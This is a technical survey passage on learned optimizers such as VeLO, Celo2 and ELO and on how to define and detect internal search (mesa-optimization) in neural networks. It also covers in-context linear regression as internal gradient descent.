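One response is to meta-train on a very wide range of tasks. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) did this in *VeLO*, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU-month is one month on one of Google's AI chips). Moudgil and colleagues say this is roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. The tasks included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimizers. For each weight matrix, VeLO has a recurrent network that takes the loss and the fraction of training completed as inputs and generates the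 weights of a tiny second network, which updates the model's individual weights. Users do not tune a learning rate, but they must specify the number of training steps in advance.

On 83 small test tasks similar to those in meta-training, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and about half of them more than four times as fast. On over 85 percent of the tasks, it also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a variant of Adam.

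Metz and colleagues also reported where VeLO failed. It fell behind tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters, including a vision transformer with 650 million. Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, VeLO was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline, even with four times as much data per step. VeLO's meta-training covered runs of up to 200,000 steps, most of them far shorter. On a model that predicts the energies of crystals, it was well ahead of the baseline for runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more ended with a higher loss than shorter ones. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

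Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks: image classification, click prediction, MRI reconstruction and molecular property prediction. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings. Within the time limit, Adam reached the target on training data in all four tasks, and VeLO in one. On held-out data, VeLO reached three targets and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several models were overfitting, so that VeLO's weaker progress on the training loss helped it on new data. This benefit would be accidental, because VeLO's meta-training rewarded a low training loss.

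They also found that the number of training steps given to VeLO in advance has to be tuned like a setting. When they gave it three quarters of the available steps as this number, VeLO reached the training target for click prediction but missed the one for molecules. With the full number, the results were reversed.

The choice of baseline affects these rankings. Rezk and colleagues did not tune Adam for each task, but their default settings included a learning rate that rises briefly and then decays, which is already a strong schedule. Metz and colleagues had compared VeLO with the best of 20 Adam settings on six tasks from an early version of the same benchmark, and VeLO matched or beat Adam on training loss in all but the molecular task. In Rezk and colleagues' test, VeLO reached the lowest training loss after a fixed number of steps only on the molecular task.

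### Celo2

Work in 2026 reduced the compute needed for meta-training by learning less of the optimizer. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 in 4.5 GPU-hours on four small image classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, without becoming unstable. It reached a lower loss than AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, while VeLO failed. On an image transformer trained for 50,000 steps, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss on held-out data in about half as many steps.

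Celo2 leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. The network supplies only the raw update for a weight matrix, which Celo2 then divides by the update's typical size. In the one-weight model, this division leaves only the sign, so w moves a fixed distance towards zero whatever the value of a. As a result, w can no longer diverge at a = 10, but it will oscillate around the minimum unless the user's schedule shrinks the steps.

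Moudgil and colleagues tested the design choices on a language model with 30 million parameters, using a simpler version called Celo2-base.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2-base | 3.812 |
| Network also predicts a magnitude | 3.900 |
| No division by the update's size | 3.961 |
| 4 units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| No random rescaling of tasks | 4.417 |

Random rescaling made the largest difference. It multiplies the model's weights in each meta-training run by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so the network receives gradients of very different sizes. This broadens the training distribution with almost no extra computation.

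The full version of Celo2 adds two hand-designed parts, both of which improved the results. AdamW handles parameters such as biases, and orthogonalization evens out the updates to weight matrices so that a few directions don't dominate them. Orthogonalization comes from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer that applies it to ordinary momentum. One variant of Celo2 differed from Muon only in applying orthogonalization to the learned network's output instead of to momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, this variant reached a loss of 3.3559, compared with 3.3564 for Muon. The learned part therefore added little to what Muon already does, and much of Celo2's advantage over AdamW may come from the hand-designed parts.

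Moudgil and colleagues tuned both optimizers fairly when they compared Celo2 with AdamW. For Celo2, they tried seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a setting that shrinks weights slightly at each step. For AdamW, they started from values that earlier work had found with more computation, then tuned the weight decay further. The best learning rate for Celo2 fell from 0.000464 at 30 million parameters to 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, a factor of 23. The user's tuning therefore made much of the adjustment to scale, which VeLO had to make by itself.

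### ELO

Celo2's short meta-training runs remain a weakness. If designers draw run lengths between 100 and 2,000 steps evenly on a logarithmic scale, as is common, half the runs last fewer than about 450 steps. Training even a small language model takes nearly 20,000 steps. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that such short runs waste computation, because every run starts from random weights and the optimizer keeps training on the early steps, which it soon learns to handle well.

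The ELO method saves each run's state at its lowest loss. The next round resumes from a saved state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts a new run. A run therefore continues for five rounds on average and reaches much later steps without increasing the total number of steps computed.

This made meta-training unstable when Huang and colleagues used it alone, since a poor optimizer accumulates errors over a long run. They therefore added guidance from an expert, a hand-designed optimizer. At each step, the model moves to a blend of the two proposals:

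θ = (1 − α) θ_expert + α θ_learned

As the weight α rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training, the score shifts from how closely the network imitates the expert to how far it lowers the loss. The imitation score treats an update's direction and length separately, so an update that points the same way as the expert's but is twice as long is penalized only for its length. The imitation score works best with a weight of 0.7 on direction. The expert has no influence by the end of meta-training, so the learned optimizer can surpass it.

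Expert guidance alone stabilized meta-training and accounted for much of the gain. The saved states improved results further, and their contribution grew at later steps. AdamW was the best expert for a simple learned optimizer that treats each weight separately, while Muon was the best for Celo2. The table gives the accuracy of two image models on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, after 50,000 steps.

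| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimizer | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO kept the simple optimizer from failing but made only a small difference to Celo2, whose built-in normalization already prevented the worst failures. Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and strength of data augmentation for each method. The learned optimizers needed stronger augmentation (more random distortion of the training images) to avoid overfitting.

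On language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than AdamW and Muon. These results are not a fully independent test, because Huang and colleagues had chosen the expert using results on the smaller model and the resume probability using results on the larger one. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss, although Celo2 still did clearly better with ELO than without it. Huang and colleagues conclude that their learned optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

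### Recombining past gradients

Another way to limit what can go wrong is to restrict the updates a network can produce. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, divide a model's weights into groups of at most 256 and store averages of each group's past gradients over separate time spans. The first covers the latest step, the next up to 2 earlier steps, then 4, 8 and so on. The network outputs only a weight aₕ for each average Sₕ and an overall scale s:

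update = −s Σₕ aₕ Sₕ

The weights aₕ are never negative and add up to one, and s lies between 0 and 2. The network can therefore select only from directions that were recently downhill. It has about 37,000 parameters, and meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four tiny models with runs of 160 steps.

Choi and colleagues tested it without any tuning on twelve unfamiliar tasks. They compared it with Adam at its recommended settings, four hand-designed optimizers tuned separately for each task, and other learned optimizers. In the language tasks below, runs with the new optimizer used Adam for the input and output layers.

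| Task | New optimizer | Adam, untuned | Best tuned hand-designed | VeLO | Celo2, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny (loss) | 3.462 | 3.781 | 3.636 | 3.846 | 5.162 |
| GPT-Tiny (loss) | 4.280 | 4.285 | 4.246 | 4.229 | 4.540 |
| Vision transformer (accuracy) | 31.2% | 25.4% | 33.5% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| Nine graph tasks (mean accuracy) | 76.4% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 74.5% |

The new optimizer beat untuned Adam on all four rows, but a tuned hand-designed optimizer beat it on two of them. When it updated all the layers itself, its loss on GPT-Tiny rose to 4.330, worse than untuned Adam. Its advantage is that it needs no hyperparameter search, whereas tuning AdamW for the vision transformer took 7.52 GPU-hours, more than eight times as many as meta-training.

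Celo2 did badly here because Choi and colleagues used fixed learning rates, taken from Celo2's published recipe or recommended by its authors. This supports the view that Celo2's success on large models depended on the user's tuning. VeLO, which sets its own step sizes, won on two rows. VeLO's meta-training included small transformers, so these tasks were much closer to its training distribution than the billion-parameter models were.

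The learned weighting clearly contributes to stability. With s fixed at 1, three training runs of the vision transformer finished normally with learned weights aₕ, but all three diverged when Choi and colleagues weighted every stored average equally. The evidence on model size is weaker. On BERT-Base, with 110 million parameters, the new optimizer and Adam both ended at a loss of 7.410. The much smaller BERT-Tiny had reached 3.462, so neither optimizer seems to have trained the larger model properly, and the tie is weak evidence of how they compare at that size.

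### What access to the gradient provides

A gradient describes the objective only at the current candidate and omits much of the problem. Suppose a model predicts y as wx and learns from a single example using squared error. At w = 0, the example x = 1, y = 2 gives the same gradient as x = 2, y = 1, although the best values of w are 2 and 0.5, respectively. An optimizer that receives only gradients must take the same first step in both cases, whereas one that receives the example could output y/x immediately.

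This is one reason why Mittal and colleagues proposed treating learned optimizers and in-context learning as versions of the same thing. They write the prediction for an input x, given a task's data D, as

f(x, g(D))

A learned optimizer uses gradients and a trained network, g, to turn the data into weights for a fixed kind of model, f. In in-context learning, g only passes on the examples, and f is a trained transformer that does the remaining computation. Whether such a transformer runs gradient descent internally is a separate question. A proposed method, iterative amortized inference, applies a trained network repeatedly to small batches of the task's data. The network can receive gradients, the examples themselves or both, and is trained at each step to improve on the previous answer.

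On linear regression with 100 coefficients, the error after one step was 51.3 with gradients alone and 16.3 with examples alone. After ten steps, the error was 0.5 with gradients and 0.3 with examples, because repeated gradients had supplied most of the missing information. Gradients worked better on harder problems. Networks trained on ImageNet tasks and tested on CIFAR-10 had an error of 14.7 percent with gradients and 28.8 percent with examples after ten steps.

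Repeated refinement without gradients was less reliable off-distribution. One network had to order 20 variables from causes to effects, refining its predictions from examples alone. When the relationships between the variables differed from those in training, its error fell from 0.51 after one step to 0.33 after five, then rose to 0.61 after ten. The extra steps applied a learned rule that no longer suited the problem, and the network had no measure of the objective to correct it.

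Learned optimizers do have such a measure, the loss, but nothing guarantees that they use it well. For a small update Δθ, the loss changes by about ∇L · Δθ, the gradient multiplied by the update and summed over all weights. The loss falls if this sum is negative and the update is small enough for the approximation to hold. The gradient gives the network enough information to meet the first condition, but the second depends on how sharply the loss curves, which the network has to estimate from past experience. A safeguard like those in power-grid solvers could reject any step that raises the loss, but it would also block some useful behaviour. VeLO, which was meta-trained to minimize only the final loss, sometimes lets the loss rise mid-run before reducing it sharply near the end.

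Access to the objective also makes the worst failures visible. If a run diverges, the user can see it in the loss curve, return to an earlier state and switch to Adam. But when a run ends smoothly at a mediocre loss, the curve doesn't reveal a problem, because nobody knows the lowest loss the model could have reached. To find out whether Adam would have done better, the user has to run Adam as well.

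## What counts as search inside a network

Most amortized solvers, unlike learned optimizers, have no optimization loop built around them. Training could still, in principle, produce a network that searches internally, because searching is one way to find good answers. Checking whether it has requires a definition of search that applies to a network's internal computation.

### Defining an internal optimizer

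*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The training algorithm meets this definition. If a network it produces does too, that network is an internal optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the kind of algorithm the network runs and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

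Good results alone do not meet the definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm, because its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that the 2019 definition was deliberately about mechanism.

Other definitions are based on behaviour. Under Alex Flint's definition, which NicholasKees and janus (2022) discuss in *Searching for Search*, a physical process is optimizing if it moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. They point out that this is hard to apply to the computation inside a network. An image classifier maps a huge range of noisy pictures to a few labels, which looks like convergence on a target, but it doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that "mesa-optimizer" was meant to describe.

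The word "search" can be used loosely for three different things: comparing several candidates, as a chess program does with moves; repeatedly improving one candidate, as gradient descent does; and merely behaving as if one had a goal, as a bottle cap does. Hubinger and colleagues count the first two as optimization but not the third, noting that an observer can always find some objective that fits a system's behaviour, even if it is only the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

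A network performs internal search if it represents candidate solutions, evaluates them, and uses the result to choose its output. The candidates may be successive versions of one solution if the network uses its evaluation of each version to produce the next.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski objected that the 2019 definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. In selection, a process can try any candidate, find out how good it is and discard it, and only the final choice matters. In control, a process acts in the world, follows a single path and can't take back a step. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile that corrects its course using its sensors. If it steers by explicit formulas, it can hit a small target without comparing two courses. A controller can also contain a selection process. A chess program, for example, is a controller because every move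 counts in the real game, but it picks each move by examining many alternatives.

Internal search is selection inside the network, and a network may be a very effective controller without it. Demski wasn't sure that the line between selection and control is sharp, and suggested that they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

### Hard cases

Suppose a delivery company runs a slow solver on every pair of addresses in a town and stores the best routes in a table. The stored routes are as good as the solver's, but looking one up doesn't involve evaluating candidates, so the table does not search. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that a model that learns the output for each input independently can never be a mesa-optimizer.

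Storing an objective is not enough for internal search. A thermostat usually stores its target temperature, so it represents something like an objective. But it switches the heater on or off by a fixed rule, without comparing what would happen in each case.

A computation can be long and generalize perfectly without containing any search. When a is positive, the lowest point of ay²/2 − by is at y = b/a. This closed-form formula gives the exact optimum for all such a and any b, however far they lie from any training data, without evaluating any other value of y. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve many linear equations at once, can take millions of steps, but its intermediate results are rewritten equations, not candidate solutions.

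A few Newton steps built into a network's layers are harder to classify. If the square-root update y ← (y + x/y)/2 starts from 1, the output after two layers is

(x² + 6x + 1) / (4x + 4)

Someone who saw only this expression would call it a formula, but the first layer's output could be recognized as a candidate that the second layer improves. The network still may not evaluate that candidate. The update is the same as y − (y² − x)/(2y), where y² − x is the slope of the objective. A network that computes this slope and corrects for it is evaluating its candidate, but a network can also get the same number by averaging y and x/y, without computing the slope. With so few steps, calling the network an optimizer or a formula may be partly a matter of convention.

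It is also unclear whether scoring several options in parallel counts as search. An image classifier scores every label and picks the highest, and a routing network does the same with unvisited cities. *Clarifying mesa optimization* notes that even attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input, might technically qualify as search because it scans many items and reweights them. The source of the scores is a more useful test. A routing network searches only if it derives its scores from the tours that would follow from each choice.

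Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, describe a network that does qualify. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false values to its variables makes every clause true. One clause might be "x₁ or not x₂". Their formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, which allow only 2⁵ = 32 assignments. They concluded that the first of the network's two blocks of layers splits the formula into clauses, and the second tests it against different assignments. The assignments are the candidates, which the network tests without a loop or a tree, and its answer depends on whether any of them satisfies the formula.

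The candidates in a network's search may also be harder to recognize than complete assignments. NicholasKees and janus note that people often search over constraints instead of solutions. For example, a traveller can choose a flight before planning the rest of the trip, and a chess player can look for threats before considering moves. A researcher who looks only for complete plans inside a network could miss this kind of search.

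*Clarifying mesa optimization* predicts that real networks will be messier still. It compares them to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits shaped by years of slower analysis. Such a network would have some features of search and lack others, and no sharp threshold would separate optimizers from the rest. Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, suggests that the concept is so fraught that looking for search may not be worthwhile. It is hard to decide whether a stack of heuristics counts as search, but the satisfiability network shows that some cases are clear enough to study.

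### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect internal search, though each is open to objection. Learning a separate rule for each of many varied problems is inefficient, whereas one compact search procedure could handle them all. Training also tends toward compact solutions. If the network's architecture can run such a procedure and gradient descent can find it, training may produce an internal optimizer.

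They illustrate the effect of variety with a simple model. Let P be the optimization that training can apply, in bits, where one bit halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose problems come in N kinds, each needing a completely different rule. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits to every problem, and must divide the rest among the N kinds. The best x maximizes

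(P − f(x)) / N + x

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x², search adds almost nothing with 10 kinds of problem, raising the total for each problem from 100 bits to 100.25. With 100 kinds, the best choice is x = 5, which raises the total from 10 bits to 12.5. With 200 kinds, the best choice is to put everything into the search procedure, which raises the total from 5 bits to 10.

Real problems, however, often share enough structure for one rule to cover many of them. On the 118-bus power grid, a single linear rule predicted generator outputs almost as accurately as a neural network. Training on varied problems also doesn't favor search if most of them have a shortcut. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph of one-way links. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, the number of steps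 a solver must examine to be sure of the right choice. Randomly generated graphs rarely needed a look-ahead of more than one or two steps. A transformer trained on 883 million of them did poorly even on five-step problems, although it had seen some in training. Another was nearly perfect after training on the same number of examples, with shortcuts removed and every look-ahead up to 20 equally common.

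A maze illustrates the claim that search is compact. A route with 1,000 left-or-right turns takes 1,000 bits to write down, and each new maze needs a new route. One path-finding program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, solves them all. But the program is short because it can reuse instructions. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, as NicholasKees and janus point out, so it would have to learn a separate copy of the procedure for evaluating candidates in each layer that uses it, which removes much of the saving.

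Training seems to favour simple functions, and penalties on large weights may strengthen that tendency. However, a function that is simple for a network, such as a smooth curve, need not be a short program. The number of weights and the computation per answer are fixed before training, so leaving weights unused has no benefit, and any computation used for search is unavailable for better rules. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expected time limits to favour ready-made heuristics, and said it was unclear how strongly realistic training selects for internal optimizers.

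The main architectural objection is that familiar search algorithms branch and repeat steps, while a single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers and no built-in way to do either. *Clarifying mesa optimization* argues that a network with n layers could run at most about n steps of a tree search, and would probably do better with heuristics.

The reply is that nobody knows what architecture search requires. The usual algorithms suit computers that do one thing at a time, while a network can work on many candidates at once. Path-finding is a good example. Suppose that, for each place on a map, a network stores which other places someone can reach from there in four steps. By combining these lists, the next layer can find everything within eight steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that for every k of at least 3, a transformer with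 k layers can look ahead

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps. This comes to 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The amount of information each layer must hold is then a greater obstacle than depth, since it has to keep a list for every place on the map.

Path-finding suits this method because all routes through the same place can share one list. In the travelling salesman problem, the best way to continue depends on which cities the salesman has already visited, so routes can share much less work. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and a hundred cities allow far too many for any network to list. The theorem therefore shows that a single pass can search, but not that it can search well on every kind of problem.

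Other proofs concern search that a transformer writes out one step at a time. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) proves that an idealized transformer can reproduce every step of standard search algorithms if its input contains the record of earlier steps. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple mechanism for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. One attention head lowers the scores of branches already tried, and at dead ends a second head raises the score for going back. Once every branch from a junction has failed, going back has the highest score. The system as a whole searches, but the alternatives are in the written record and each forward pass only picks the next step.

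Even if suitable weights exist, gradient descent has to find them. It improves a network through small changes, and a partly formed search procedure may be no better than none. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with star-shaped maps, on which several roads of equal length lead out from a centre. The network is given a destination at the end of one road and must name the first stop on that road, without writing out any reasoning. Each network trained on roads of only one length, so it could not learn short roads first and build on them.

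A small transformer trained from scratch learned to handle three steps but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. Much larger language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, reached five steps after further training, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven from a few examples in its input. These figures are generous because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of roads. Models trained on five-step problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps, even though models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. The larger models could therefore run a procedure that they had failed to learn from training directly on the longer problems.

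Saparov and colleagues showed that mixing easy and hard problems makes the procedure much easier to learn. Ma and Sojoudi proved that an idealized form of gradient descent, given carefully chosen examples, can teach a two-layer transformer to write out a depth-first search that works on unseen graphs. But Saparov and colleagues found that learning became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not solve this. The evidence supports a conditional version of the argument, in which training can produce internal search when the problems cannot be solved well in an easier way, the architecture suits a parallel method, and easier problems lead up to harder ones. It gives little reason to expect search in every network that performs well.

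### Testing a real network

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while processing an input. To test for search, they could try to read off the candidates and their evaluations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for king safety in a chess network, which might respond to the number of pieces on the board instead, because the two are usually correlated. A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from a description of the problem.

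A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't detect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an example in a language model. Methods that look for directions in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, revealed how the model recalled facts but not how it planned. Studying attention and sparser features of the same model did reveal the planning.

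Activation patching tests whether a network uses a quantity. Researchers run the network on two inputs, replace one activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure how the output changes. Suppose a route-finding network seems to give the north road a value of 0.9 and the south road 0.4, and chooses north. In a second run, the north road is blocked further along, and its value is 0.1. If copying the 0.1 into the first run makes the network choose south, the value affects the choice. A learned rule could still produce this result. To show that the network evaluates the road, researchers must also trace how the distant blockage changed the value through any representations of the stops in between.

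Saparov and colleagues attempted such a reconstruction. Working backwards from the output, they changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected it, then used patching to identify which parts of the input each one depended on. The result supported the idea that the network uses the parallel method described above, in which each layer extends the set of places the network has found to be reachable. This counts against a prediction in *Clarifying mesa optimization* that networks trained on mazes would not apply one procedure repeatedly, at least for small networks whose training data left no useful shortcuts.

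Patching can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and because features often overlap, changing one may disturb others. An explanation can also look right at every step but fail as a whole. If each of ten steps matches the network on 95 percent of inputs and the errors are independent, all ten match on only 60 percent. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require checks on sequences of steps as well as on single ones. They compare the explanation with the network's internal states, and substitute the explanation's results into the network to see whether the output stays the same. All these checks use inputs from a chosen distribution, so an explanation that passes them may still be wrong about what the network does on other inputs.

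Another test for search is to give the solver more computation, since a search that ran out of time should improve. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their reasoning, the models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. But this doesn't establish that the models search within a single pass. Processes other than search also benefit from extra time, such as a thermostat bringing a room closer to its target temperature. The satisfiability network does search, but it has no way to use more time. The test is more informative for networks that can repeat their layers.

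Researchers can also test for search by changing the objective. A network that takes its goal as an input and searches for ways to reach it should handle goals that training never paired with a given map. Patching can test this more directly by replacing the network's internal representation of the goal. But a table of routes between every pair of 100 addresses also gives the correct route to each new destination, so the test needs new maps as well as new goals. Failing the test doesn't rule out search, because a network may search for solutions to one fixed objective built into its weights.

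A network's errors on unfamiliar problems can reveal how it works. When Xu and colleagues tested language models on longer roads than those in training, most of the wrong answers were stops too far along the correct road. A model guessing among ten roads would pick the correct one a tenth of the time. The pattern of errors suggests that the models traced the road back from the destination and stopped too early. On tasks with three or more roads, the small transformer's attention also concentrated on the correct road when the network had learned the task, and spread evenly over all the roads when it had not.

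But when a network traces a road backwards on a star-shaped map, each stop has only one stop before it, so the network never has to choose between or evaluate alternatives. It is therefore not searching in the sense defined above. These results are good evidence that the network runs a procedure with several internal steps, but weaker evidence that it compares candidates.

### Why generalization cannot settle the matter

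Success on unfamiliar problems can't replace these tests, because a closed-form formula can also succeed without search. Failure doesn't rule out search either. When Saparov and colleagues trained a transformer on look-aheads of up to 12, it also solved problems that needed 13 or 14 steps but none that needed more, and a search that ran out of layers would fail in the same way.

Good generalization can rule out memorization, but it doesn't show that a network tests assignments. Palumbo and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million formulas. With five variables, there are 40 possible clauses that pair two distinct variables, and about 848 million ways to choose ten of them, so a network that answered new formulas correctly could not simply have memorized the training set. It could, however, have learned a method that doesn't test assignments. The clause "x₁ or x₂" means that if x₁ is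 false, x₂ must be true. The standard fast algorithm follows chains of such implications and declares the formula unsatisfiable if assuming some variable is true implies that it is false, and assuming it is false implies that it is true. A network that had learned this algorithm would give the same answers on every formula as one that tested assignments correctly.

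## Regression in context and the claim of internal gradient descent

Linear regression is useful for distinguishing algorithms that agree on familiar problems, because its standard algorithms are simple enough for us to calculate how each should respond to a change in the data. The best-known claim that training has produced an internal optimizer is also about linear regression. According to this claim, transformers learn from examples in their input by running gradient descent across their layers.

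### Learning a rule from the prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, gave in-context learning a form in which problems have exact answers. Each problem has a hidden list of weights, w. Each example pairs a list of numbers, x, with the output y = w · x, which multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. The transformer receives

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_N, y_N, x_query

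and has to predict w · x_query. Every training sequence has a random w of its own, so the network has to work out the rule from the examples.

The transformer is therefore an amortized solver for a family of optimization problems. The examples describe the problem, the candidates are lists of weights, and the objective is the squared error on the examples:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Least squares, the standard direct method, computes the minimum exactly. If the outputs contain no noise, it recovers 20 weights from 20 examples.

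Garg and colleagues trained a standard transformer on regression problems with 20 weights. Its squared error, scaled so that always answering zero gives 1, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Retrieving a stored answer could not explain this accuracy, because choosing the best of the 32 million lists of weights used in training for each new problem would have given an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 lists did about as well, although the best of those would have given an error of about 0.5. The original network also stayed reasonably accurate when the outputs were noisy or when the query came from a different region than the examples.

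### One attention layer as one gradient step

One gradient step of size η on L, starting with all the weights at zero, gives

w = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the prediction for the query is

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

An attention layer can compute this sum. At each position in the sequence, it forms a key, a value and a query, which are learned linear functions of the numbers stored there. It takes the dot product of one position's query with every position's key, then adds up the values, weighted by the results. Linear attention skips the softmax that standard attention uses to make these weights positive and add up to one. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the outputs yᵢ multiplied by η/N, and the query is x_query, linear attention produces exactly the prediction above.

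This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's version, each position holds an input together with its output, and the layer updates the examples as well as the query. It replaces each yᵢ with the residual left after the weight update. The next layer can then take a gradient step on these residuals, so K layers carry out K steps.

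Suppose the hidden weight is 2 and the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = −1, y = −2. With η = 0.5, the first layer predicts 0.25 × (6 + 6) = 3 for a query of x = 3, which corresponds to a weight of 1. The unexplained parts of the outputs are now 1 and −1. The second layer adds 0.25 × (3 + 3) = 1.5, bringing the prediction to 4.5. The correct answer is 6, so each layer halves the remaining error.

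Akyürek and colleagues had independently proposed that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. Their construction needed several layers in sequence to carry out a single step, and they compared the performance of trained transformers with that of gradient descent. The simpler construction made it possible to compare the weights directly.

### What training found

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten weights and ten examples, with inputs between −1 and 1. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best across 10,000 problems. The two had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. After a simple rescaling, the layer's weights also matched the weights constructed by hand to perform that step, and averaging the two sets gave a layer that worked equally well.

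The trained network and gradient descent also matched off-distribution. When the inputs or the hidden weights were larger than in training, both got worse by the same amount. Both diverged when applied repeatedly, but lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps once the researchers scaled each update down to three quarters of its size. These shared failures are better evidence that the network uses gradient descent than shared accuracy is, because any good regression method would be accurate on familiar problems.

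The evidence is weaker for networks closer to those in ordinary use. The trained network resembled gradient descent less closely when it used softmax attention and layer normalization, which rescales internal vectors to a standard size. A two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two when inputs and outputs occupied separate positions, as words do in text. Its first layer seemed to copy each output next to its input, leaving only the second layer to do the regression.

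In a sequel, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers*, von Oswald and others extended the claim to transformers that predict each element of a sequence from the ones before it.

Whether these networks meet the definition of an internal optimizer depends partly on their depth. A single layer computes one sum, which could equally be called a formula, and the only candidate it evaluates is the starting point of zero. A deeper network that follows the construction also evaluates candidates it has produced. Each layer passes on the part of the example outputs that the current weights don't explain, which measures how badly those weights fit the examples, and the next layer uses this to improve the fit.

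### How gradient descent responds to a shift

To test the claim on unfamiliar data, we need to know how gradient descent would behave on it. With a single hidden weight and noiseless outputs, it behaves like the one-weight learned optimizer described earlier. Each step multiplies the size of the error by |1 − ηλ|, where λ is the curvature of L and equals the average of xᵢ². With many weights, the same rule applies separately along each principal direction of the inputs, using that direction's curvature. The table shows the results for η = 0.5.

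| Curvature λ | Error multiplied at each step by | Error after ten steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 58 |

In the example above, the inputs were 1 and −1, so λ was 1. Inputs of 2.24 and −2.24 give λ = 5. When the inputs slightly more than double, a procedure that halved the error increases it by half. A network that fails on larger inputs may therefore still be running gradient descent, but with a step size that suits only its training data.

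Other shifts should cause gradient descent little trouble. If every output is ten times as large, the curvatures stay the same, because they depend only on the inputs. The hidden weights, the predictions and the errors all grow tenfold, so the squared error grows a hundredfold and the relative error does not change. If the inputs point in new directions but are just as spread out, the accuracy should also stay the same. A network that fails badly under either shift is not running ordinary gradient descent on the new data.

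Deeper networks seem to have learned to handle uneven curvature. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with several linear attention layers beat the same number of plain gradient steps, and that a variant they call GD++ described them much better. Before each step, GD++ also shrinks the inputs along directions where they are large. This changes a curvature λ to

λ(1 − cλ)²

where c is a constant. With c = 0.1, curvatures of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44, so a single step size suits both much better. But the correction has a limited range too. It leaves a curvature of 20 unchanged and turns 30 into 120.

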